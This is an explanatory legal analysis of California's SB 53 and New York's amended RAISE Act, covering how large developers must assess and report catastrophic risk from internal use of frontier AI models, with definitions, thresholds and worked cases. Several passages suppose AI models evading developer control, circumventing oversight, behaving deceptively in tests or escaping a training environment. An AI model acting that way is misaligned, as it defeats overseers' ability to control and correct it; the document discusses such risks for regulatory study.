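# Reporting Catastrophic Risk from Internal Use of AI Models under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

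## The two laws and whom they bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, address catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework (a document on how they assess and manage such risks), issue a report when they release a model, and notify the state of serious incidents. These developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, even if no one outside the company uses those models.

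A developer can use a model internally as soon as training yields a usable version, while customers may get it months later or not at all. In the meantime, the company's engineers can have it write code, run experiments or look for security holes, often with access to systems that customers would never touch. Most outside checks, such as published test results and user complaints, begin at release. Yet an unreleased model can already be dangerous, because a thief can copy its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers) or the model can get around its developer's controls.

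Neither legislature spelled this reasoning out. SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text. They list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, but none mentions internal use, and the finding on incident reporting concerns only "post-deployment impacts". New York's findings are much the same. The concern about internal use appears in the operative provisions. A framework must cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" and address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Incident reports must state whether internal use played a part. The California legislature explained its reasoning about internal use only in SB 53's last section, to justify keeping the assessments out of the public record.

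### From SB 1047 to the March 2026 amendment

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He turned to a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside risk assessment and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53's findings cite both the group and its report.

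Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, but the Transparency Act came from amendments made on 5 September, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The Senate accepted the amendments eight days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the new law. In his signing statement, Newsom offered the Act to other states as a blueprint, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

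New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) presents that text as an answer to the objections that had defeated SB 1047, since it required no "kill switch", imposed no liability on companies that merely adapt someone else's model, and exempted universities. The original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk", with a floor of 100 deaths or injuries, and had its own tests for who counted as a large developer.

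Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. The changes came in a chapter amendment, which New York uses to revise a law that the governor has signed on condition that it be changed. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

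New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole article that the original Act created and replaces it with a new one, most of it copied word for word from California's law, including the findings. Much of the commentary from the winter of 2025–26 therefore describes a statute that will never take effect. Hochul had already promised "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" in a release carried by EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the same release, Assemblymember Alex Bores said New York's law goes beyond California's "in significant ways", and it does add a registration duty, a shorter deadline for incident reports and an office with power to write rules.

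### Which models and which companies

The two states now share a set of definitions that build on one another. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A *frontier developer* is a person, in practice a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power for it. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

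The count of operations includes the first training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, they set it tasks and reward good results. If a model used 7×10^25 operations in pretraining and 4×10^25 in reinforcement learning, neither stage would reach the threshold alone, but the laws would cover the model because the total is 1.1×10^26.

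Now suppose that the developer distills this model into a smaller one, using 2×10^25 operations to train the small model to imitate the large model's answers. On a plain reading, the small model is not a frontier model, because the large model's training run was not the small model's "original training run" and the developer has not modified the large model. One could argue that the operations used to produce the answers also count, since the answers became the small model's training data. Even if that added another 3×10^25, the total would be 5×10^25, half the threshold. A regulator could bring the small model over the threshold only by counting the large model's own training (1.3×10^26 in all), and the text offers no obvious basis for doing so.

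The answer can change if the developer makes the small model by removing some of the large model's weights and retraining the rest. The developer has then modified a preceding foundation model, so the computing used for the large model counts too.

| Model | How the count runs | Total operations | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model after pretraining | 7×10^25 | 7×10^25 | No |
| Large model after reinforcement learning | 7×10^25 + 4×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
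| Small model distilled from the large one | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 | No, on a plain reading |
| Small model cut down from the large one and retrained | 1.1×10^26 + 1×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |

The original RAISE Act had closed this gap. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a computing cost above $5 million. Some lawyers expected the distillation clause to stay. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which tried to describe the law as it would stand after the agreed changes, still lists distilled models among those covered. But section 1420 of the amended Act uses California's definition and does not mention distillation. That history also weakens any argument that New York's law still covers distilled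 models, since a court would see that the legislature repealed an express clause covering them. The argument is a little more open in California, where SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, but a liberal construction still has to start from the words.

A large developer can therefore use a distilled model inside the company as widely as it likes without covering it in the framework or in the summaries for the state. This is a serious gap if the small model has nearly the abilities of the large one, which is the goal of distillation. Newsom raised the same objection to SB 1047. SB 53 partly addresses it by encouraging developers to report incidents with models below the threshold and by protecting employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks from any foundation model. The bill's findings also acknowledge that models from smaller companies or models behind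 the frontier may one day need further legislation.

A company that plans the 1.1×10^26 run above is a frontier developer from the day pretraining starts, because intending to use that much compute is enough. Its model crosses the threshold only when the running total passes 10^26, three quarters of the way through the reinforcement learning. Read literally, the laws do not cover the model if staff use an early version before then. A regulator could reply that the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that the label applies to the model from the start.

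The other case is a company that downloads someone else's model, trained with 9×10^25 operations, and adds 2×10^25 of its own. The total is now 1.1×10^26, so the model looks like a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the full amount, and the company itself has used only 2×10^25. On that reading, neither company is bound with respect to this model, because neither used enough operations on its own.

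The revenue test determines who owes the main duties under both laws. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents, but only a large frontier developer must have a framework and send summaries of internal-use assessments. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a giant corporation therefore qualifies as large. If a laboratory takes a large minority investment, the investor's revenue does not count unless the investor has control. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass 500 million dollars during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

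A revenue threshold is an awkward fit for internal use. A well-funded company that trains a frontier model, uses it only internally and sells nothing has little or no revenue, so it owes the state no summary. The original RAISE Act would have covered such a company because its threshold was $100 million in spending on computing. New York replaced that with a revenue threshold to align with California.

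By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company or model falls under the law. At present they mostly cannot, because only the developer knows its count of operations. Any change is up to the legislature. New York's yearly reports, which start in 2028, may also propose amendments.

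### The receiving offices and New York's register

In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. SB 53 requires it to set up channels for incident reports and for the confidential summaries, restrict access to the summaries, review the incident reports that developers send, and publish anonymised yearly figures on those reports. The only rules the Act expressly empowers it to make are those designating federal requirements that can stand in for California's incident reporting. The Attorney General enforces the Act.

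New York created a dedicated office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt the rules needed to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including the submission of frameworks to the office. This makes New York's law more adaptable than California's, because DIGIT can clarify vague provisions by regulation, while in California only the legislature or a court can settle their meaning.

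It has had little time to do so. The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) in Newsday. The appointee, Marc Gilman, is the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and staff already at the department were working on the law with him, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. On 10 November the state opened the portal through which large developers must register before the new year. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes the portal's opening and the department's published explanations of the deadlines. *New York RAISE Act*, a National Law Review compliance guide from after mid-November, reports that under the department's guidance the internal-use summaries are due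 within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The guide mentions no regulation adopted under section 1429. Companies can learn from the department's guidance what the office expects, but guidance is easier to revise and contest than a rule.

Section 1428, which has no counterpart in California, requires registration. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section, requires the statement to list the names under which the company does business, its principal address and New York offices, three contact persons, and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or has held one in the past five years;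 a publicly traded company need only list holders of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes the list of filers, so from 2027 the public will know which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

This is only a filing requirement, and the office does not license or approve companies. The items that section 1428 lists for the disclosure statement describe the company and its owners, not its models or how it uses them, though the office may require further information. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day after notice and a hearing. That is 365,000 dollars for a full year, less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The Attorney General's larger penalties may also apply. The penalty clause is loosely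 drafted, since it refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that the Act never defines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that when the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies that do not register would work.

Alongside the portal, Hochul launched a testing centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot examine unreleased models and will learn little about internal use.

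### How far New York's law extends

Under section 1425, the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in ...". SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The limit hardly matters for a model on general sale, because someone in New York will be using it. But if a model never leaves the company, the Act's coverage depends on where the company does its work. If a Californian developer gives a team in its Manhattan office access to an unreleased model, the model is presumably operating in part in New York. The same would seem to be true if the staff are all in San Francisco and the model runs on servers near Buffalo. However, "operating" could refer to where the model runs or where its users are, and DIGIT has a reason to clarify which.

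The limit applies to models, not developers. A company may sell one model in New York while keeping a newer one, and the staff and servers for it, entirely in California. The company is then a large frontier developer with a disclosure statement on file in New York, but the Act does not cover the newer model. The company sends the summary of risks from that model's internal use only to Cal OES.

New York also exempts Empire AI, the state's public-private computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The commentary on the original Act describes a condition that universities not transfer their rights in the work to a commercial company, but the amended text has no such condition. Working with a university does not exempt a company. The amended Act does not cover government bodies either, because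 it defines a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation. California's Act contains neither an academic exemption nor a definition of "person".

### Standing against federal action

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it, or that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. The contract exception could directly affect reporting on internal use. If a developer runs a model in-house on classified work under a contract that forbids any disclosure, the duty to report to Cal OES does not apply to the extent of the conflict. SB 53 also overrides local rules, so no California city or county can add its own law on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's Act has no exception for federal law or contracts. The lack of a federal law exception makes little difference,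 since the US Constitution makes valid federal law prevail even if a state statute does not say so.

So far, the pressure from the White House has been more political than legal. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can displace one, as can a federal agency acting within powers Congress has given it, and a court can strike one down. The administration was still promoting federal legislation in place of state laws when the RAISE amendment became law. None of the accounts from November 2026 mentions a federal statute that displaces either Act. They treat New York's start date as firm and include a third state, Illinois, whose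 SB 315 also begins in 2027 and adds independent audits.

If federal incident-reporting rules appear, Cal OES and DIGIT may each designate those that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rules then satisfies the state's incident duty, though in New York it must still send DIGIT copies of its reports. Federal rules can't replace the duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments, because that duty is in a separate section of California's law and a separate subdivision of New York's. A developer that reports incidents to the federal government would therefore still have to send the summaries to both states.

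## What counts as internal use

The duty to send confidential summaries depends on the term "internal use", which neither state defines. None of the twelve definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers it. The New York State Senate's full text of the amended RAISE Act has sixteen definitions, but the four it adds cover only "person" and the state department, superintendent and office that will run the law.

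Both Acts use the phrase "internal use" in their rules on frameworks, summaries and incident reports but do not define it, so its meaning has to come from the terms around it.

### Deployment and the developer's own use

Under both Acts, to *deploy* a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that gives a model to all its own engineers has therefore not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report, although researchers often call this "internal deployment".

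The definition of deployment has one exception, for third-party access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to an outside laboratory for safety tests without publishing anything first. The exception does not make that access internal use, so the laboratory's work may fall into neither category.

New York began with a much broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties, so a company's own use counted as deployment. Before letting its engineers work with a new model, a large developer would have had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The Act also prohibited internal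 use that would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The original definition of deployment excluded using a model for training, development, evaluation or compliance with the law. The bill that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 limited this exception to use that was reasonably necessary for those purposes. The legislature removed the words "as reasonably necessary" before passing the bill, so a developer would not have had to show that a training or test run was necessary. The exception covered evaluating "other frontier models", but it covered training and developing only the model itself, so a company that used one model to help build its successor would have been deploying the first model.

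The March 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. A large frontier developer must now describe how it handles the risk from internal use and summarise its assessments for the state, but the Act itself no longer forbids any use, however risky. The amendment also removed the express exception for a developer's own training and testing, because the exception in California's definition concerns only third parties. A regulator could argue that training and testing now count as internal use in New York, but this argument is weak because the legislature was copying California's text and probably gave the point no thought. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), California had defined deployment by third-party access since at least July 2025.

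### The word "extensively"

One item in the list of framework contents is worded differently, requiring the developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) criticises both states for leaving "extensively" undefined. A company cannot tell whether the test is how long or how much staff use the model, how deeply it reaches into the company's systems, or how far the company relies on its output.

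In the statutes, "extensively" appears only in the item on internal review, so extensive use has a smaller role than in Kwon and Casper's description, where it is the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The duties to manage the risk from internal use and to send summaries have no such qualifier. If ten engineers try out a model for a week, that is internal use even if it isn't extensive, and any assessment the company makes of the resulting catastrophic risk belongs in its summary. The vagueness of "extensively" does matter for the internal review, because a company can expand access team by team and never reach a point at which it must treat the use as extensive.

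The item also suggests what internal use means, because it treats internal use, like release, as something a company decides on. Companies decide to give a model to their engineers, but they do not usually make a comparable decision each time a training process runs the model.

### A narrow and a wide reading

That clue suggests a narrow reading, in which internal use means the developer uses a model to do work, typically by having staff use it for coding, research or security. The wide reading includes any time the developer runs the model, such as during training and testing. Storing the weights on a server would not count under either reading, though the framework must separately cover how the company protects them.

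The best textual argument for the narrow reading comes from the definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Courts generally try to give each word in a list its own meaning. If "use" already included every training run and test, "development" would add little. Training would therefore fall under development, and internal use would mean use inside the company. This argument is weaker because the categories can overlap. When a model fixes bugs in the company's software while engineers study its mistakes to improve it, the company is both using and developing it.

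Supporters of the wide reading can point out that both legislatures excluded evaluations elsewhere but wrote no such exclusion for internal use. The definition of "deploy" excludes evaluations, and the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out deceptive behaviour by a model in a test designed to elicit it. The framework must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms during internal use, and a model can do that during training as well as when it is used for work.

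California's legislative record supports both sides. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the final vote, says the summaries matter because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". It quotes the governor's working group on the need for oversight of "internal testing and safety controls", and concludes that the bill will allow some scrutiny from initial training onwards. But it also describes the summaries as covering "models that developers use for internal purposes", which sounds like models being used for work. The July version of the bill, which Bennett summarises, required developers to describe the "testing procedures" they would use to assess the risk from internal use. Under that wording, testing is a way to measure the risk and is separate from the use itself. The final text replaced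 the phrase with "assessing and managing".

How "internal use" is read matters more for the summaries than for the framework. A framework must address catastrophic risk, which by definition can arise from development, so training risks belong in it on either reading. The summaries cover only risk from internal use, so on the narrow reading, a company that assesses whether its model could break out of a training environment does not have to report the result to the state.

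The narrow reading fits the statutory text somewhat better, but the wide reading fits the committee's stated reason for requiring summaries. A California court would also have to weigh the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally. New York's office could settle the matter by rule. Until then, a developer that follows the wide reading takes little legal risk, since the summaries are confidential and neither Act penalises a company for sending too much.

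### How researchers and companies define it

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) gives the most widely used academic definition of internal deployment: making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". This requires that someone in the company receive access, so it covers a model given to the company's own testers but not one that runs only inside an automated training process. The definition therefore falls between the two readings.

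Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, adapts this definition and calls internal deployment an umbrella term, covering both models that the public will never see and models awaiting release, and work ranging from small tasks for the legal department to largely autonomous research. He cites GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before releasing it. The other definitions he collects differ on who counts as an insider. One from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, allows for a few outside experts, while one from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only models available exclusively to Meta personnel.

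Kwon and Casper come closest to the narrow reading. They distinguish internal deployment, in which a system is already performing tasks and generating value, from development, in which a company is still building a tool that is "not yet operational". But they doubt that this distinction will stay clear in practice, because a system can do useful work while the company collects data from that work to improve it. A company may also come to rely on an experimental system gradually, with no identifiable moment of deployment.

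*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, covers both Acts and takes a broader view of internal use. It includes the period when companies deploy their best models internally for "weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation, and iteration", so the two papers differ on whether safety testing counts. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

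Lawyers and companies have mostly paraphrased the duty, and small changes in wording alter its scope. Mayer Brown (2025) repeats the phrase "use it extensively internally". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a duty to submit summaries of "internal catastrophic-risk assessments", so that "internal" describes the assessment rather than the use. Taken literally, that would include a company's own study of how customers might misuse a released model, but exclude an outside consultant's study of the risks from staff use. The statute instead covers any assessment of risk from internal use, whoever carries it out. Anthropic, in endorsing SB 53, wrote of risk "from the use of internally-deployed models", which is close to the narrow reading.

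The EU's AI Act offers one example of an express boundary between testing and use. It applies to systems that a company puts into service, including by supplying them for its own use, and exempts research, testing and development before that point. Stix and colleagues argue that "putting into service" can reasonably cover internal deployment, while Pistillo treats the question as open. A court would still have to decide when testing ends and service begins, but it would know that the legislature meant to treat testing differently.

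Kwon and Casper suggest avoiding the question of what counts as internal use. A regulator could ask whether a model does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This test would track risk closely, but the regulator would depend on the company's own description of the facts. Alternatively, a company's obligations could begin once the total computing power it spends on running a model passes a threshold. That would be harder to evade, but it could miss a dangerous model that is used little or cover a harmless one that is used heavily.

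### Six cases

The following cases assume a large frontier developer covered by both Acts. Except in the last two cases, its model's training has used more than 10^26 operations and the model has not been released.

| Case | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use the model as a coding agent | Internal use | Internal use | Not due |
| The model acts in a reinforcement-learning environment | Not internal use | Internal use | Not due |
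| An outside evaluator runs the model | Not internal use | Unclear | Not due |
| An affiliate or contractor works with the model | Depends on who is a third party | Depends on who is a third party | Due if the user is a third party and the work is not mainly development or evaluation |
| Staff use a checkpoint from below the threshold | Outside both Acts | Outside both Acts | Not due |
| Staff use a model that customers also have | Internal use | Internal use | Due at release |

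If two thousand engineers use a coding agent to write and test code in the company's own repositories, that is internal use on any reading. The framework must cover the risk, and any assessment of it goes into the summary. The company must also apply the framework's review procedure if the use is extensive, as it surely is with two thousand engineers. But if access began with thirty people and grew by a few teams a month, the company could have delayed the review for most of a year and still claimed to follow its framework.

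Suppose a company trains a model in a reinforcement-learning environment, where the model attempts a million tasks on a simulated computer network. A program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights. The company uses the results only for training. On the narrow reading this is development, so the framework must address its dangers, but the company can leave an assessment of them out of the summary. That omission is serious because a model that finds a way out of the simulation can do damage even if nobody has put it to work. The company must report critical safety incidents on either reading, but its answer to the question about internal use depends on which reading it adopts.

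Suppose instead that the company uses bug reports from its own software as training tasks and adopts the fixes that pass its tests. The run then both trains the model and produces work that the company uses. It should count as internal use even under the narrow reading, at least once the company starts adopting the fixes.

An outside testing organisation spends four weeks checking whether a company's model can help make biological weapons. The company has not deployed the model, because the third party's access is primarily for evaluation. This is also not internal use on the narrow reading, since the evaluator is not doing the company's work. The wide reading might cover it if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but probably would not if the evaluator runs its own copy. The company's framework must still describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. But if the company never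 releases the model, no transparency report will show what part outside evaluators played.

The exception could also cover much more than laboratories. Suppose the developer gives the model to twenty corporate customers, who use it in their ordinary business for three months and report any problems. Under the statutory wording, the developer's purpose in providing access seems to be what matters. If that purpose is mainly to gather feedback, the developer can argue that this is evaluation and publish nothing until the general release. The argument is weaker if the customers pay or the developer makes little use of their reports.

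If a developer lets a sister company under the same parent use its model to run warehouses, whether that counts as internal use depends on whether the sister company is a third party. Both Acts define "affiliate" for the revenue test, but neither defines "third party." A sister company is a separate legal person, and the legislatures wrote "together with its affiliates" when they wanted to treat a corporate group as one, which suggests that a sister company is a third party. On that view, the developer has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report. In ordinary business language, though, a third party is often someone outside the group. On that view, this is internal use, which calls for a confidential document instead of a public one.

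The developer might try to avoid both duties by arguing that the sister company is not a third party and that its work does not count as the developer's internal use. A regulator has a good answer, because the duty concerns "internal use of its frontier models", and "its" refers to who owns the models, not who uses them. If the group counts as one body for deployment, use anywhere in the group should count as internal.

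Whether a contractor counts as a third party depends largely on its role. A freelance programmer who works under the developer's direction is effectively an insider. A data-labelling firm that receives the model to help improve it is a third party, but the exception for developing or evaluating the model applies. A firm that uses the model to build the developer's payroll system is harder to place, because that work does neither. On a literal reading, the developer has deployed the model to that firm and owes a public report. The developer would argue that the firm is its agent, not a third party, and a court would probably agree if the firm could use the model only for the developer's work.

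A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A company might plan to train a model with 3×10^26 operations but let its staff use a checkpoint saved at 9×10^25. Even the wide reading does not obviously cover a model below the threshold. The checkpoint would stay below it after the main run passed it, so the staff could keep using the checkpoint for years without coming under either Act.

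Neither Act limits internal use to finished models, so once a checkpoint is over the threshold, it should make no difference that training is still going on. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company gave staff several versions during late-stage training "for provisional internal use and evaluation". That is internal use on either reading.

A company may sell access to a model and publish a transparency report on it while its own staff continue to use it. Several research definitions of internal use would exclude this case because they cover only models available exclusively within the company. The statutes contain no such limit, so the company must keep sending summaries of any assessments of the risk from staff use. The transparency report may not cover the version staff use. As Kwon and Casper describe, companies often run "helpful-only" models internally,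 which comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. The report would describe the model with its safeguards on, so if the company stopped sending summaries at release, the state would have no regular account of the version without them.

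## What counts as catastrophic risk

In both Acts, the duties on internal use cover only *catastrophic risk*. A company can leave any other danger out of its framework and summaries, however widely its staff use the model.

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must also be a risk that the developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed one billion dollars. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

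- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, repeats the definition and its exclusions almost word for word, but the surrounding provisions differ. New York does not instruct its courts to construe the Act liberally, but DIGIT can interpret the definition by rule. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. That could help the developer in a lawsuit after a disaster, but it does not change which risks the framework must cover.

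Legislators settled the definition of catastrophic risk late in both bills. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised for a hearing that month, differed from the final text on nearly every element, and so did the original RAISE Act printed by the New York State Senate.

| Element | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Original RAISE Act | Both Acts now |
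|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, same wording | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| Grouping of harms | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No limit | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Only as a crime without meaningful human intervention | Only without meaningful human oversight |
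| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, without meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but most other changes to California's draft narrowed it. Short summaries of the two laws often give the numerical thresholds but omit the list of things a model must do for a risk to count. That list excludes more risks than the thresholds do.

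### Likelihood and cause

Neither Act defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, so a company cannot make a risk unforeseeable by declining to look for it. This standard is hard to apply to a new model because often only the developer knows enough to say what a reasonable developer would have anticipated.

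"Material" excludes trivial risks but sets no minimum probability. Suppose a company estimates a 50 percent chance that one of its agents will destroy $900 million worth of data, and a 1 percent chance that another will destroy $1.1 billion worth. The expected losses are $450 million and $11 million, but only the second danger can be a catastrophic risk, because only it exceeds the $1 billion threshold, and it counts only if a 1 percent chance is material. A regulator would reply that an agent able to destroy $900 million worth of data could probably destroy a little more, and the company would then have to estimate how much more and how likely that was.

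The July draft would have required each developer to explain how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk, and those explanations would have shown how developers interpreted "material." The final Act has no such requirement. The framework must still describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and readers may be able to infer from those what the developer considers material.

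Under the phrase "materially contribute," the developer's activity need not be the main or last cause of the harm, so a terrorist's decision to act on a model's advice does not take the risk outside the definition. Under the original RAISE Act, when a human had intervened, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated it. The amended Act has no such test. In California, business groups wanted the bill to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text contains no such clause.

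### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The casualty threshold is 51 people. The natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and monetary damage do not combine, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of property would meet neither test. Neither Act defines "serious injury".

Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency count. It is less clear whether lost business counts. If an agent shuts down a port for a week and shippers lose two billion dollars in sales, it may have damaged very little property, and a developer could argue that lost sales are not lost property. The US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment counts economic losses instead. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the assessment treats a cyberattack on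 data as a national-level event once losses reach one billion dollars, which the Playbook adjusts to about 1.4 billion for inflation. The state Acts don't adjust their threshold for inflation, so it falls slightly in real terms every year. California's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover catastrophic risk, so the Department of Technology has no duty to review the threshold.

Companies may set their own thresholds far higher than the Acts do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites OpenAI's framework, which describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A danger that could kill 200 people or destroy $5 billion worth of property is far below that threshold but well above the one in the Acts. A company with such a definition must still address harm at the Acts' lower threshold, because its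 framework must cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

### A single incident

Neither Act explains when several losses count as one incident. Insurers face a similar question, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of a company whose policy pays at most five million dollars per claim. A data breach at the company affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer still owes at most five million dollars, because the breach was a single occurrence.

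If courts counted by cause, one release of a pathogen would be one incident even if the deaths spread over months and continents. The same would be true of a self-copying program that damaged thousands of companies. But the analogy to insurance is limited because policies usually define their terms, and it is weaker for a long campaign of separate acts. California's July draft covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature removed those words. A court would probably not treat a campaign as a single incident merely because the same model carried out all of it.

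### What the model must do

In its September analysis, the Assembly committee traces the list to the governor's working group, which had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee reasoned that each item had previously required expert knowledge. This reasoning fits the items on weapons and cyberattacks better than the one on evading control, which has no obvious counterpart among human experts.

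The weapons category requires only that the model help, and a human can direct it throughout. Most discussion of this danger concerns customers, but it also arises inside a company. The public version of a model would not give advice on growing a pathogen, but an employee with access to a helpful-only version could get that advice.

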